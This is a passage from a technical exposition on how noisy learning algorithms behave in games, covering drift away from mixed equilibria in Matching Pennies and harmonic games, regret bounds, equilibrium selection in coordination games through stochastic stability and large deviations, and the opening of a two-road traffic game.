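The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the circling doesn't affect the distance from the equilibrium, which behaves exactly like that of a Brownian motion in the plane. If s = 1 and play starts at the equilibrium, the chance that it is within 1 unit of the equilibrium is 39 percent at time 1, 4.9 percent at time 10 and 0.5 percent at time 100. Lotidis and colleagues prove that this process has no invariant distribution. The probability that play is in any given bounded region tends to zero over time.

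### Times to leave and to return

The same paper has a theorem for null-monotone games in general, in continuous time. It requires an interior equilibrium, noise in every direction and a regularizer that makes play respond smoothly to the running totals. Distance is again the Fenchel coupling F, with starting value F₀. For small ε > 0:

- The expected time until F has risen by ε is at most 2ε/(κs²), where s² is the smallest noise variance in any direction and κ > 0 depends on the regularizer and the region.
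- The expected time until F has fallen by ε is infinite.

The second part follows by contradiction. On average, the gradients leave F unchanged and the noise does not lower it. If the mean time until F first reaches F₀ − ε were finite, the average of F at that time would be at least F₀, which is impossible because F equals F₀ − ε when it gets there.

In the game with two numbers and s = 1, play that starts 1 unit from equilibrium comes within 0.5 with probability 1, even though the expected time to do so is infinite. In 13 percent of runs, play first gets 100 units away, which takes thousands of units of time. Longer detours are rarer, but their duration grows faster than their probability falls, which is why the expected time is infinite.

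### Smaller steps only delay the departure

Agents that move in rounds face a second outward push. A step along the gradients leaves the circle at a tangent, which multiplies the squared distance by 1 + γ². With errors of total variance σ², the mean squared distance Dₙ follows

Dₙ₊₁ = (1 + γ²)Dₙ + γ²σ².

Most of the growth in Dₙ comes from the errors until Dₙ reaches σ², and from the steps after that. Without errors, agents that start exactly at the equilibrium stay there. With errors, when σ² = 1 and γ = 0.1, their root-mean-square distance from it is 1 after 70 rounds and about 145 after 1,000. With the costs in place, this distance levelled off at 0.34.

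At γ = 0.01 the distance reaches 1 after about 6,900 rounds. Cournot firms can get as close to equilibrium as they like by learning more slowly, but here a lower rate only delays the drift away from equilibrium. A vanishing rate doesn't help either. With γₙ = 1/n, the mean squared distance tends to 3.68(D₀ + σ²) − σ², which exceeds its starting value D₀. Lotidis and colleagues note that the expected distance still grows without limit if the rate shrinks so slowly that Σγₙ² is infinite.

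They prove that, for learning in rounds, the expected value of F tends to infinity in every null-monotone game, provided that a change in the totals always moves play by at least a proportional amount. Gradient steps without limits on actions satisfy this condition. Matching Pennies does not, because an agent that already plays heads 99.9 percent of the time hardly changes its behavior when heads gains a further lead. They conjecture that their results on the times to leave and to return also hold in rounds.

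### Matching Pennies and harmonic games

In Matching Pennies, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities with which the agents play heads. Agent 2 wins one unit from agent 1 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The only equilibrium is p₁ = p₂ = ½. For exponential weights, the Fenchel coupling is

H = −½ ln[4p₁(1 − p₁)] − ½ ln[4p₂(1 − p₂)].

This "energy" is zero at the equilibrium. An agent adds 0.51 to it by playing heads 90 percent of the time, and 1.61 by playing heads 99 percent of the time. Without noise, continuous play keeps H constant and so never comes near the edge of the square of possible (p₁, p₂). If independent noise of strength s enters each running total, the expected energy rises at the rate

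s²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)].

The push from noise is strongest at the mixed equilibrium. It falls to 4 percent of that strength when each agent plays one side 99 percent of the time, but it is positive whenever both agents play each side with nonzero probability.

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, extend this analysis to harmonic games. A finite game is harmonic if there are positive weights mᵢ and a profile q, in which every action has positive probability, such that

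Σᵢ mᵢ[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(qᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] = 0  for every profile x.

Two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium belong to this class, and so do some games that are not zero-sum. Suppose agent 2 wins or loses two units in Matching Pennies while agent 1 still wins or loses one. The game is no longer null-monotone, but it is harmonic with weights 2 and 1. For regularized learning in continuous time with noise in every direction, Cauvin and colleagues prove the following about harmonic games:

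- The expected energy tends to infinity.
- Play leaves every closed region in the interior of the strategy space in finite expected time, and the expected time to come back from near the boundary is infinite.
- No proper face of the strategy space is a stable attractor. A proper face is a set of mixtures in which at least one agent never uses some action, such as the edge of the square where agent 1 always plays heads. (This result also requires a bounded regularizer, which negative entropy is.)

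Matching Pennies shows why the third result holds. At each corner of the square, one agent loses every round, so its other action improves relative to the one it is playing until the agent switches. The paper also proves that in every finite game, each agent comes arbitrarily close to a pure action in finite time. Play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium, and Matching Pennies has none, so play never settles.

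### Noise from the agents' own coin flips

In Matching Pennies, the agents' randomization creates noise even without measurement errors, because an agent that reacts to its opponent's actual choices, rather than to the underlying probabilities, receives noisy feedback. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) study this case in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, using repeated rounds and a constant learning rate. For zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers, they prove that the share of rounds play spends in any closed region in the interior of the strategy space tends to zero with probability 1.

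They also prove a stronger result for exponential weights with a small enough learning rate: in two-agent games whose payoff matrix has no repeated entry within a row or column, agents spend almost all rounds close to pure actions. In one simulation of Matching Pennies, both agents started at the equilibrium and used a learning rate of 0.1. Within 3,000 rounds, play had reached the edge of the square and was moving around it from corner to corner.

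Lotidis and colleagues simulated Matching Pennies with Gaussian errors instead, using exponential weights, learning rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and error standard deviations of 1 and 2. They ran 100,000 simulations of 100 steps for each combination, starting from random points. In all four combinations, the final positions were densest near the corners. The theory gives no long-run distribution that these positions could approximate. Over 100 steps, the accumulated error in one of an agent's running totals has a standard deviation of 1 with the lower learning rate and smaller errors, and 4 with the higher rate and larger errors. An agent picks the leading action 73 percent of the time when the gap between its two totals is 1, and 98 percent of the time when the gap is 4.

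When agents update in rounds, play can reach the boundary without noise. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) summarizes earlier proofs that exponential weights does so in zero-sum games with exact feedback. Noise matters most near the equilibrium, where the steps alone push play away only weakly.

Agents that see only the payoff of the action they chose must also estimate the payoffs of the others. A standard estimate divides the observed payoff by the probability of the chosen action and records zero for the rest. It is correct on average, but a payoff of 1 from an action with probability 0.01 is recorded as 100. *The Harder Path* (2026) points out that the variance of this estimate has no upper limit, because probabilities can become arbitrarily small. The noise therefore gets worse as play nears the corners, and theorems that assume bounded noise do not cover this case.

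### Convergence to the boundary remains unproved

Neither paper on noisy play in finite games proves that play converges to the boundary with probability 1, and Cauvin and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does not. Their expected energy could tend to infinity even if every run kept returning occasionally to the middle of the square. Bailey and colleagues' result on the share of rounds also allows infinitely many returns, as long as they become rare enough.

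In continuous time, play in a harmonic game either converges to the boundary with probability 1, or returns to every interior region with probability 1, though the expected wait is infinite. The unconstrained game with two numbers is of the second kind, and Cauvin and colleagues compare play in harmonic games to Brownian motion in this respect. They contrast it with older models in which the noise acts on imitation or biological reproduction and play in zero-sum games typically converges to the boundary.

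The difference matters little for forecasting, because in either case the mixed equilibrium is a bad guess about what the agents will do in a given late round.

### No finite game is strongly monotone

One might hope that Matching Pennies is a special case and that the concentration theorem covers other games in which agents randomize over a finite list of actions. It covers none of them. Agent i's gradient is the list of payoffs to its actions,

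vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)) for each action a,

and it depends only on what the others do. Take two profiles x and x′ that differ only in agent i's mixture. Then vᵢ(x′) = vᵢ(x), and for every other agent j the difference x′ⱼ − xⱼ is zero. So

⟨v(x′) − v(x), x′ − x⟩ = 0,

whereas strong monotonicity requires at most −λ‖x′ − x‖², which is negative.

The argument does not depend on the payoffs, so it applies to every finite game in which some agent has a choice. A Cournot firm's gradient falls as the firm expands, whereas an agent that plays heads more often doesn't make heads any less profitable for itself. Only other agents' reactions can correct its mixture, and in Matching Pennies those reactions make play cycle. Learning can still succeed in other finite games because strict equilibria attract play for a different reason, discussed under coordination games.

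### A bonus for randomizing

The usual repair is to change the payoffs. Agent i receives

uᵢ(x) − τ Σₐ xᵢₐ ln xᵢₐ,

where xᵢₐ is the probability of action a and τ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the mixture: zero for a pure action and largest when all actions are equally likely. In a zero-sum game the original payoffs contribute nothing to the monotonicity inequality, and the bonus contributes

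−τ Σᵢ Σₐ (ln x′ᵢₐ − ln xᵢₐ)(x′ᵢₐ − xᵢₐ) ≤ −τ‖x′ − x‖²,

because the logarithm has a slope of at least 1 between 0 and 1. The new game is strongly monotone with λ = τ. (The gradient of the entropy is unbounded near pure actions, so the theorem for learning in rounds also requires agents to keep all probabilities above some minimum, or to use a bonus with bounded gradients.)

Play now concentrates around the equilibrium of the new game. In this logit equilibrium, each agent plays each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by τ. In Matching Pennies, the Nash and logit equilibria are both at one half because the game is symmetric, so this example doesn't show how they differ. If agent 2 instead wins three units when both coins show heads, and all other stakes remain at one, each agent plays heads one third of the time in the Nash equilibrium.

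| Bonus τ | Agent 1 plays heads | Agent 2 plays heads | Total gain available from best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash equilibrium) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 32.3% | 34.6% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 31.1% | 46.6% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 47.2% | 52.1% | 0.93 |

The last column adds up what each agent could gain in the original game by switching to its best action while the other stays put. *The Harder Path* notes that this gap is at most proportional to τ, which suggests choosing a tiny bonus. But a tiny bonus also pulls weakly. The costs in the original game with two numbers are themselves a bonus for randomizing, in quadratic form, if one reads each number as an average of choices between +1 and −1. With costs of τxᵢ²/2 and no limits on actions, the long-run mean squared distance from equilibrium is

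γσ²/(2τ − γ(1 + τ²)).

For σ² = 1 and γ = 0.1, this gives a typical distance of 0.34 at τ = 0.5 and 1.0 at τ = 0.1, where 1.0 is the distance from the center of the square to the middle of an edge. At τ = 0.05, the denominator is negative and the distance grows without limit. Agents using τ = 0.1 would have to lower γ to 0.01 to reduce the typical distance to 0.23.

In some methods, the bonus rewards closeness to a reference strategy. The designer updates this strategy from time to time so that the modified equilibrium approaches the original one. In *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, Zhang and Stella (2026) object that these methods require tuning the strength of the bonus and the timing of the updates, which is harder still when payoffs are unknown or changing. They propose a rule without a bonus, the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics, in which agents shift probability towards actions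 that earn more than their current average. This rule converges in zero-sum games if feedback is exact.

Noise leaves a lasting error in this rule too. An action that is no better than average will look better in some rounds and worse in others, and the rule responds only when it looks better. Zhang and Stella prove that the sum of squared gains from switching eventually stays below a bound proportional to the noise level σ. Their theorem assumes a vanishing learning rate, so it does not cover a constant one.

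A forecaster can use the logit equilibrium only if the agents' objectives contain the bonus. A forecaster who adds the bonus to a model only because the theorem assumes it is predicting the play of different agents.

### The regularizer inside the learning rule is not such a bonus

With exponential weights, the regularizer hᵢ is the negative entropy, so subtracting it rewards entropy, as the payoff bonus does. But the payoff bonus enters the running total every round, whereas an agent subtracts the regularizer only once from a total that keeps growing. After n rounds, maximizing the total minus hᵢ is equivalent to maximizing the average payoff minus hᵢ/(γn). The regularizer therefore acts as a bonus of size 1/(γn), which shrinks to zero as n grows.

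Suppose one of two actions earns 0.1 more per round than the other. With γ = 0.1, exponential weights plays the better action 73 percent of the time after 100 rounds and 99.995 percent of the time after 1,000. An agent with a payoff bonus of τ = 0.1 would settle at 73 percent.

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) confirms that regularizing the learning and changing the rewards have different effects in sequential games with hidden information, such as poker. Under a monotonicity condition, regularized learning keeps returning close to its starting point. When the rewards were changed, learning converged to a slightly modified equilibrium.

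### What the regret bound still guarantees

Agents whose play drifts to the corners can still have low regret. Fix any mixture p for one agent and let F measure the distance between p and its play. By an inequality that Lotidis and colleagues use throughout, one round of regularized learning raises F by at most

γ⟨v̂, x − p⟩ + γ²‖v̂‖²/(2K),

where K measures the curvature of the regularizer. Now add this up over T rounds. Since F is never negative, the average amount by which p would have beaten the agent's actual play is at most

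F₀/(γT) + γG²/(2K),

where G² bounds the mean square of the feedback. The first term, which fades with time, is the cost of starting from the wrong place. The second, which stays, is the cost of overreacting to each round. Noise increases G² but does not change the form of the bound. (The errors themselves also affect the comparison between actions, but they average out over many rounds.)

When exponential weights starts at fifty-fifty in Matching Pennies and receives exact feedback, the bound after T rounds is (ln 2)/(γT) + γ/2. After 10,000 rounds, it equals 0.051 at γ = 0.1 and 0.012 at γ = 0.01.

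In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret keeps time averages near equilibrium. One agent's average payoff is the negative of the other's, so the payoffs actually earned cancel when we add the two regrets. The sum is the total amount the agents could gain by best-replying to each other's average mixture. In Matching Pennies at γ = 0.1, this total is at most 0.10 after 10,000 rounds, so each agent's average probability of heads is within about 5 percentage points of one half. Each agent's average payoff is also within 0.051 of zero, its equilibrium value.

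It may seem odd that play can move to the corners while its average stays in the middle. Let z₁ be the gap between agent 1's totals for heads and tails, and let x₂ = 2p₂ − 1. Each round changes z₁ by −2γx₂, so the average of x₂ over T rounds is

(z₁ at the start − z₁ at the end)/(2γT).

Agent 1 plays almost purely once z₁ is a few units from zero, but the average of x₂ is far from zero only if z₁ has grown in proportion to T. For example, if z₁ is 20 from zero after 10,000 rounds at γ = 0.1, agent 1 plays one side almost all the time, but agent 2's average is off by only 0.01.

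The averages can be closer to equilibrium than the general bound guarantees. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied gradient steps with exact feedback in zero-sum games with two actions per agent and a fully mixed equilibrium. Unless play starts at the equilibrium, it is on the boundary in all but finitely many rounds. Even so, total regret after T rounds grows only in proportion to √T at any constant learning rate, so regret per round goes to zero and the averages converge exactly to the equilibrium. Regret grows this slowly because each trip around the equilibrium takes longer than the last. The agents make only about √T trips in T rounds, and regret accumulates mainly in the few rounds in which an agent switches from one action to the other.

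Bailey and colleagues found a similar pattern for exponential weights when agents react to sampled actions. They simulated 90 random zero-sum games with 10, 20 or 40 actions per agent for 20,000 rounds each. Regret after T rounds grew roughly like T raised to a power between 0.33 and 0.73. They have not proved that this growth continues.

### When the average is a useful forecast

For example, a transit company might check tickets on one of two lines each day while a fare dodger picks a line to ride. The company wins if the lines match. If both learn as above, the company will check each line on about half of all days over a long period. This is enough for it to plan how many inspectors to train for each line, and it can use the average payoff to estimate roughly how many dodgers it will catch. An analyst can also compute an approximate equilibrium by stopping the learning process and taking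 the average mixture.

But the dodger cares about which line the company will check tomorrow. If its strategy has drifted to a corner, the company checks the same line day after day, and anyone who looks at last week's checks can ride the other line without a ticket. An equilibrium strategy would protect the company against such an observer, but you can't tell from the average that this protection is missing.

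The average also hides streaks of losses. Suppose z₁ and z₂ have drifted so far out that each reaches 20 before turning back. At γ = 0.1, an agent takes about 29 rounds to go from playing heads 5 percent of the time to playing it 95 percent of the time, but about 100 rounds pass between one agent's switch and the other's. During those 100 rounds, one agent loses about 86 units to the other, and then their roles reverse. In equilibrium, the net result of 100 rounds has a standard deviation of 10 units. An agent with reserves of 50 units would very rarely go bankrupt over such a period at equilibrium, but here it would go bankrupt before its average recovered.

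The average also reacts slowly when the game changes. If the equilibrium moves after 10,000 rounds, even agents that play the new equilibrium perfectly need another 10,000 rounds to bring their average halfway there. Zhang and Stella give this as a reason to prefer rules whose current play converges.

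## Coordination games: several equilibria and rare moves between them

Two agents each choose A or B. If both choose A, each earns 2. If both choose B, each earns 1. If their choices differ, both earn nothing. The game has three Nash equilibria: both agents play A, both play B, or each plays A with probability one third. Predicting that play will be at equilibrium therefore leaves three possibilities, in which each agent earns 2, 1 or ⅔ per round on average.

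(A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria, meaning that an agent who deviates alone does worse. Which equilibrium noisy learning leads to, and whether play stays there, depends on where the noise enters.

### Errors in the payoff feedback

Suppose both agents use exponential weights with γ = 0.1. An agent's behavior depends only on the gap between its running totals for A and B. If the other agent plays A with probability p, A earns 2p and B earns 1 − p, so each round changes the gap by

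γ(3p − 1 + error).

The gap tends to rise if the other agent plays A more than a third of the time and to fall otherwise. Two agents who both lean towards A reinforce each other's lean, as do two who lean towards B. Even without noise, a slight joint push towards either action therefore drives play away from the mixed equilibrium.

The starting point strongly affects which equilibrium the agents reach. With exact feedback, agents who start by playing A half the time play it 95 percent of the time after about 25 rounds, while agents who each start by playing A 30 percent of the time end at (B, B). If the errors in the feedback are Gaussian with variance 1, agents who start at 30 percent have about a one in five chance of ending at (A, A), according to a linear approximation around the mixed equilibrium.

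Once play is well on its way to (B, B), it almost never turns back. Let both agents start by playing B 95 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of −3. As long as both gaps stay below −2, each agent plays B at least 88 percent of the time, so A's average disadvantage is at least μ = 0.64 per round. The probability that a sum of such steps ever rises by h is at most

e^(−2μh/(γσ²)).

With h = 1 and σ² = 1, the chance that either gap ever climbs back to −2 is at most about 5 in a million. If neither does, both gaps keep falling and are near −100 after 1,000 rounds, while the accumulated errors have a standard deviation of only 3.2. Both agents could double their earnings by moving together to A, but neither gains by moving alone.

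In the Cournot market, every new error moved the firms' output, so play could not converge. Here the errors still change the totals, but an agent whose gap is −100 will almost certainly play B whether the next error is +1 or −1. The accumulated payoff difference grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the accumulated error grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. Play can therefore converge to a strict equilibrium even though the noise persists and the learning rate is constant.

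Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, proved that, in continuous time, strict equilibria remain stable and attracting under payoff noise of any size. Cauvin and colleagues proved that a single profile is stochastically asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. A profile is stable in this sense if, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, play that starts close enough to it stays nearby forever and converges to it.

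Noise also rules out some long-run outcomes that are possible with exact feedback. Cauvin and colleagues simulated a game of entry deterrence in which noiseless play converges to a profile that is not pure from about half of all starting points. With any noise, play converges to such a profile with probability zero, because only pure equilibria can be limits. They also prove that every agent comes close to a pure action in finite time, but this theorem is less informative about how long that takes. For exponential weights, the bound on the expected time to come within ε of a pure action grows exponentially in 1/ε², although the agents in this coordination game take only a few dozen rounds.

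*The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) gives convergence results for learning in rounds that cover constant learning rates. From a suitable start, exponential weights approaches a strict equilibrium at a geometric rate, and projected gradient steps reach it in a finite number of rounds. Errors in the feedback can grow over time if they grow more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds, but any bias must fade. Cauvin and colleagues later pointed out a gap in the part of the proof that extends convergence to a whole neighborhood of starting points. The calculation for (B, B) above does not rely on that part.

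### Sets that are closed under better replies

Some games have no strict equilibrium, and others have one that play may never approach. Play can still settle on a set of actions without settling on a single action profile.

Matching Pennies can be extended with a third action, staying out. An agent who stays out alone loses 2 and the other gets 0, while two agents who both stay out earn 1 each, so both staying out is a strict equilibrium. But if both agents are playing heads or tails, one who switches to staying out gets −2, which is worse than the −1 from losing at pennies. The total payoff for staying out therefore keeps falling further behind, and the agents end up playing Matching Pennies. Noise then drives them away from the mixed equilibrium, as in the two-action game, but not back to staying out.

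A list of actions for each agent is closed under better replies if, from every profile on the list, an agent who switches alone to an action off the list becomes worse off. In this example, heads and tails for both agents form a closed list, as does staying out for both. A strict equilibrium is a closed list with one action per agent. Cauvin and colleagues proved that the set of all mixtures over a list is stochastically asymptotically stable exactly when the list is closed.

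Ritzberger and Weibull introduced the concept and showed that every game has a minimal closed list, meaning one that contains no smaller closed list. They also showed that a minimal closed list never includes a dominated action. According to Boone and Mertikopoulos, membership of a minimal closed list is the only robust prediction about regularized learning. In the example, a forecaster can say that the agents will keep choosing between heads and tails, but not how often they will choose heads in a given week.

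Checking whether a list of actions is closed requires knowing which deviations are profitable, but not by how much. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) study what this information can predict when feedback is exact. They show that, without ties, the mixtures over a list of actions are stable exactly when the list is closed. This result is especially useful in weakly acyclic games, where a chain of improvements by one agent at a time leads from any profile to a pure equilibrium. Without ties, the smallest attractors of these games under exponential weights are exactly the strict equilibria.

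Preferences are not enough for sets of profiles that do not come from separate lists of actions. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game for three agents with two actions each, whose eight profiles form the corners of a cube. Seven corners make up a closed set, because any agent who moves alone to the eighth loses. But when two of the agents randomize about evenly on one face of the cube, the third gains on average by moving towards the opposite face, and play leaves the set. A sufficient condition for stability under exponential weights uses the size of the payoffs. For every profile β in the set and every α outside it, the sum

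Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β)]

must be negative. It adds up what each agent would gain by switching alone from its part of β to its part of α.

Payoff sizes also affect which of several stable outcomes the agents reach. If both agents earned 200 at (A, A) instead of 2, each agent would still rank the outcomes in the same order, and (B, B) would still be stable. But A would be the better action whenever the other agent plays it in more than one of every 201 rounds, so hardly any starting point would lead to (B, B).

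### Errors in the actions

Agents who receive correct feedback can still make mistakes in their actions or experiment on purpose. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) introduced stochastic stability for systems with continual random disturbances. An outcome is stochastically stable if its long-run probability remains positive in the limit as the error rate tends to zero. This differs from stochastic asymptotic stability, which concerns whether play that starts near an outcome stays near it.

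*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which more successful actions spread but agents keep making errors. In a simple version, 12 agents play the coordination game against one another. In every period, each agent plays the best reply to the previous period's actions, except that with probability ε it plays the other action by mistake.

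If everyone intends to play B, two or three errors have no lasting effect, because B is still the best reply in the next period. With 4 agents on A, the two actions tie. Assume that a tie is enough to make everyone switch. Leaving B then takes 4 simultaneous errors, whereas leaving A takes 8. Because everyone always intends the same action, the population has only two states, and the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of moving between them:

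| Agents | Error rate ε | Mean wait to leave B (periods) | Mean wait to leave A (periods) | Long-run odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 450 | 62 million | 140,000 to 1 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 215,000 | 2 × 10¹³ | 97 million to 1 |
| 24 | 0.05 | 72,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 18 billion to 1 |

A rough estimate of the odds in the first row is (1/0.05)⁸⁻⁴ = 160,000, since leaving A takes 8 errors and leaving B takes 4. The wait to leave B is much shorter than 160,000 periods. It is 450, because any 4 of the 12 agents can make the errors, which gives 495 combinations. The results also depend on details of the rule, such as how agents break ties. If agents kept their old action in a tie, leaving B would take 5 errors and leaving A would take 9, the wait to leave B would be 5,400 periods, and the odds would be 490,000 to 1.

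As ε tends to zero, the odds in favor of A tend to infinity, so only A is stochastically stable. Unlike payoff errors, action errors select one strict equilibrium regardless of where play starts. But this prediction takes longer to hold as the error rate falls.

Suppose the agents act once a minute and start at B. With an error rate of 0.05, they switch to A after 7.5 hours on average and then stay there for about 118 years. With an error rate of 0.01, the switch takes 150 days on average, or 590 years if the agents act once a day. In that last case, an operator who replaces the agents every two years should forecast B, even though the long-run odds against B are 97 million to 1.

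### What the long-run forecast is sensitive to

The stochastically stable outcome need not be the one with the highest payoffs. Kandori and colleagues show that in symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria, the population selects the risk-dominant one, in which agents play the action that does better against an opponent who plays each action half the time. In the game above this is A. Suppose two payoffs change, so that B earns 1 whatever the other agent does and an agent who plays A against B loses 1. A is then worth playing only if at least two thirds of the others play it. Leaving B takes 8 errors and leaving A takes 4, so the population spends almost all its time at B, where everyone earns half as much as at A. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that later work found this link to risk dominance under a wide range of learning rules.

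The agents' attitude to risk also changes how many errors it takes to leave each equilibrium. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that, as noise vanishes, the difference in how hard the two equilibria are to escape determines the long-run odds. In the original game with 12 agents, leaving B takes 4 errors and leaving A takes 8. If each agent instead values a random payoff u at −ln E[e^(−u)], a standard formula that penalizes risk, A becomes the better choice when 42 percent of the population plays it, rather than a third. Leaving B then takes 6 errors and leaving A takes 7. At ε = 0.05, this lowers the odds in favor of A from 140,000:1 to 22:1.

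A further assumption is that errors are equally common everywhere. Agents might instead make errors at rate ε at A but only ε³ at B, for example because they are more careful when they earn little. The probability of leaving B is then of order ε¹², and the probability of leaving A is of order ε⁸. At ε = 0.05, the odds are about 130,000 to 1 in favor of B. Two analysts who agree on the payoffs and best replies can therefore make opposite long-run forecasts if they disagree about when agents make errors.

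### Where the noise enters

Even noise in payoffs can have different effects, depending on how an agent's behavior responds to it. Cauvin and colleagues compare three continuous-time models that are identical without noise. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that an agent plays A, let d be A's payoff advantage over B, and let s_A² and s_B² be the noise variances for the two actions. With independent noise for each action, their equations give:

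| Model | Average rate of change of L | Consequence in the coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| An agent adds up noisy payoffs (exponential weights) | d | Only (A, A) and (B, B) are stable |
| Random shocks hit the reproduction of a population | d − (s_A² − s_B²)/2 | (B, B) is unstable if s_B² exceeds s_A² by more than 2 |
| Agents imitate one another after noisy comparisons | d + (p − ½)(s_A² + s_B²) | If the variances add up to more than 4, one agent playing A and the other B is stable too |

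In the imitation model, p is the agent's own probability of playing A. Noise in this model reinforces whatever an agent already does, and enough of it can keep two agents playing different actions, which earns them nothing. The shocks to reproduction instead act like a change in the payoffs. Bravo and Mertikopoulos observe that such shocks lead to equilibria of a modified game, whereas errors in observed payoffs do not require modifying the game. Knowing only that feedback is noisy is therefore not enough to forecast play.

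*Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (Chasparis, 2017) combines a constant learning rate with action errors. Agents know only their own actions and payoffs, and all payoffs must be positive. After each round, an agent shifts probability towards the action it has just played, in proportion to the payoff it received. With a small probability, it plays a random action instead of using its learned probabilities.

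Without these random actions, agents can get stuck at a profile that is not an equilibrium, because any positive payoff reinforces the action that earned it. Suppose every payoff in the coordination game is raised by 1, and one agent starts by playing A with a probability of 90 percent while the other starts by playing B with the same probability. At a learning rate of 0.1, there is a 13 percent chance that they never play anything else. Chasparis proves that, as the rate of random actions tends to zero, the invariant distribution concentrates on pure profiles in every game with positive payoffs. He leaves the proof excluding non-equilibrium pure profiles to later work.

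Forgetting old feedback also affects whether agents can leave (B, B). If agents add up all their past payoffs, the gap keeps falling and leaving becomes harder over time. If they instead reduce their old totals by 1 percent each round, at γ = 0.1, the gap settles around −10, and Gaussian errors will eventually move play to (A, A). But with an error variance of 1, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.7, so it would have to move 14 standard deviations to make an agent indifferent between the actions. The long-run distribution of play for these agents does not depend on where they start, but they would take longer to reach it than anyone will run them.

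### Large deviations

Counting errors works when agents have a few actions and make distinct mistakes. For gradient steps with continuous noise, we instead add up how improbable each stretch of movement against the gradient is. Large-deviations theory does this for every path. When the learning rate is small, almost all moves from one resting place to another follow the path with the smallest total improbability.

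The clearest results concern stochastic gradient descent, in which a single learner takes noisy steps to minimize a function f. They also apply to agents whose payoffs are all equal to −f, if there are no limits on their actions, since their gradient steps together amount to gradient descent on f. For Gaussian errors with variance σ² in every direction, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues show in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* that the long-run probability of finding the learner near a minimum with value fᵢ is roughly proportional to

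e^(−2fᵢ/(γσ²)).

Physicists call this the Boltzmann-Gibbs distribution, with the learning rate as the temperature. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected time to reach the best minimum grows like e^(E/γ). In simple cases, E is 2/σ² times the height the learner has to climb.

Suppose f has two minima, with values 0 and −0.1, and the lowest pass between them is at 0.2. With σ² = 1 and γ = 0.1, the exponential terms give odds of 7 to 1 in favor of the better minimum and a wait of about 55 rounds to leave the worse one. At γ = 0.01, the odds are 500 million to 1 and the wait is about 2 × 10¹⁷ rounds. These estimates leave out factors that matter less as γ shrinks. In a Cournot market, a lower learning rate made the forecast more accurate and the wait moderately longer, but with several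 equilibria the wait grows exponentially in 1/γ.

The learner can favor the worse minimum if the noise varies from place to place. Suppose the error variance in the same example is 4 on the better minimum's side of the pass and 1 on the worse minimum's side. In one dimension, the noise-adjusted barrier is then 2 · 0.3/4 = 0.15 for leaving the better minimum and 2 · 0.2/1 = 0.4 for leaving the worse one. The learner spends most of its time at the worse minimum because the weaker noise there dislodges it less often. Unequal error rates had the same effect in the population of 12 agents.

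An average wait can also be misleading. Azizian and colleagues tested their formula on a function with three minima, running gradient descent 500 times at each of several learning rates. Each run started near the middle minimum and stopped when it reached the best one, which was on one side. Some runs went there directly, but others first fell into a deeper trap on the other side. The expected time depends mainly on how hard it is to escape that trap, even though a given run may never enter it. The logarithm of the average time grew in proportion to 1/γ, and the slope was close to the predicted one.

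No comparable formula exists for games in general. If the agents' payoffs differ, their gradients usually do not follow the slope of a single function, so there is no function whose heights can be compared. One can still define how unlikely a path is, but finding the most likely path is a separate optimization problem, and play may cycle instead of settling at a point. The results for gradient descent also assume that the learner can move anywhere, but mixed strategies have boundaries, where agents that learn from cumulative payoffs get stuck.

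In large populations, the predicted equilibrium can also depend on the order in which one takes the limits of population size and noise. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* points out that stochastic stability describes a fixed number of agents whose error rate tends to zero. With many agents and a low but fixed error rate, play may concentrate on a different equilibrium, as it does in some spatial games with three actions. In *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm and Staudigl (2015) began to analyze the case where the population grows while the noise stays fixed. They derive how improbable a given path of play is, but leave the full theory for games with several stable states to future work.

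## A two-road traffic game: fast learning fails without any noise

Every morning, drivers choose between two roads from a suburb to the city center, and each road gets slower in proportion to its traffic. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, point out that congestion games like this one are among the few in which theorists have proved that many learning rules reach equilibrium. This game also has only one equilibrium flow, so there is no problem of choosing between equilibria. Yet if drivers learn too fast, traffic never settles, even when they know the exact travel times.

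Let N be the total amount of traffic and x the share on the first road. The travel times are

c₁ = αNx  and  c₂ = βN(1 − x),

in units chosen so that α + β = 1. Traffic is in equilibrium when both roads take equally long, which happens at x = β. From here on, b stands for this equilibrium share. It is one half if the roads are identical. The model treats drivers as a continuum, so no single driver's choice affects the travel times.

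### A strongly monotone game with two actions

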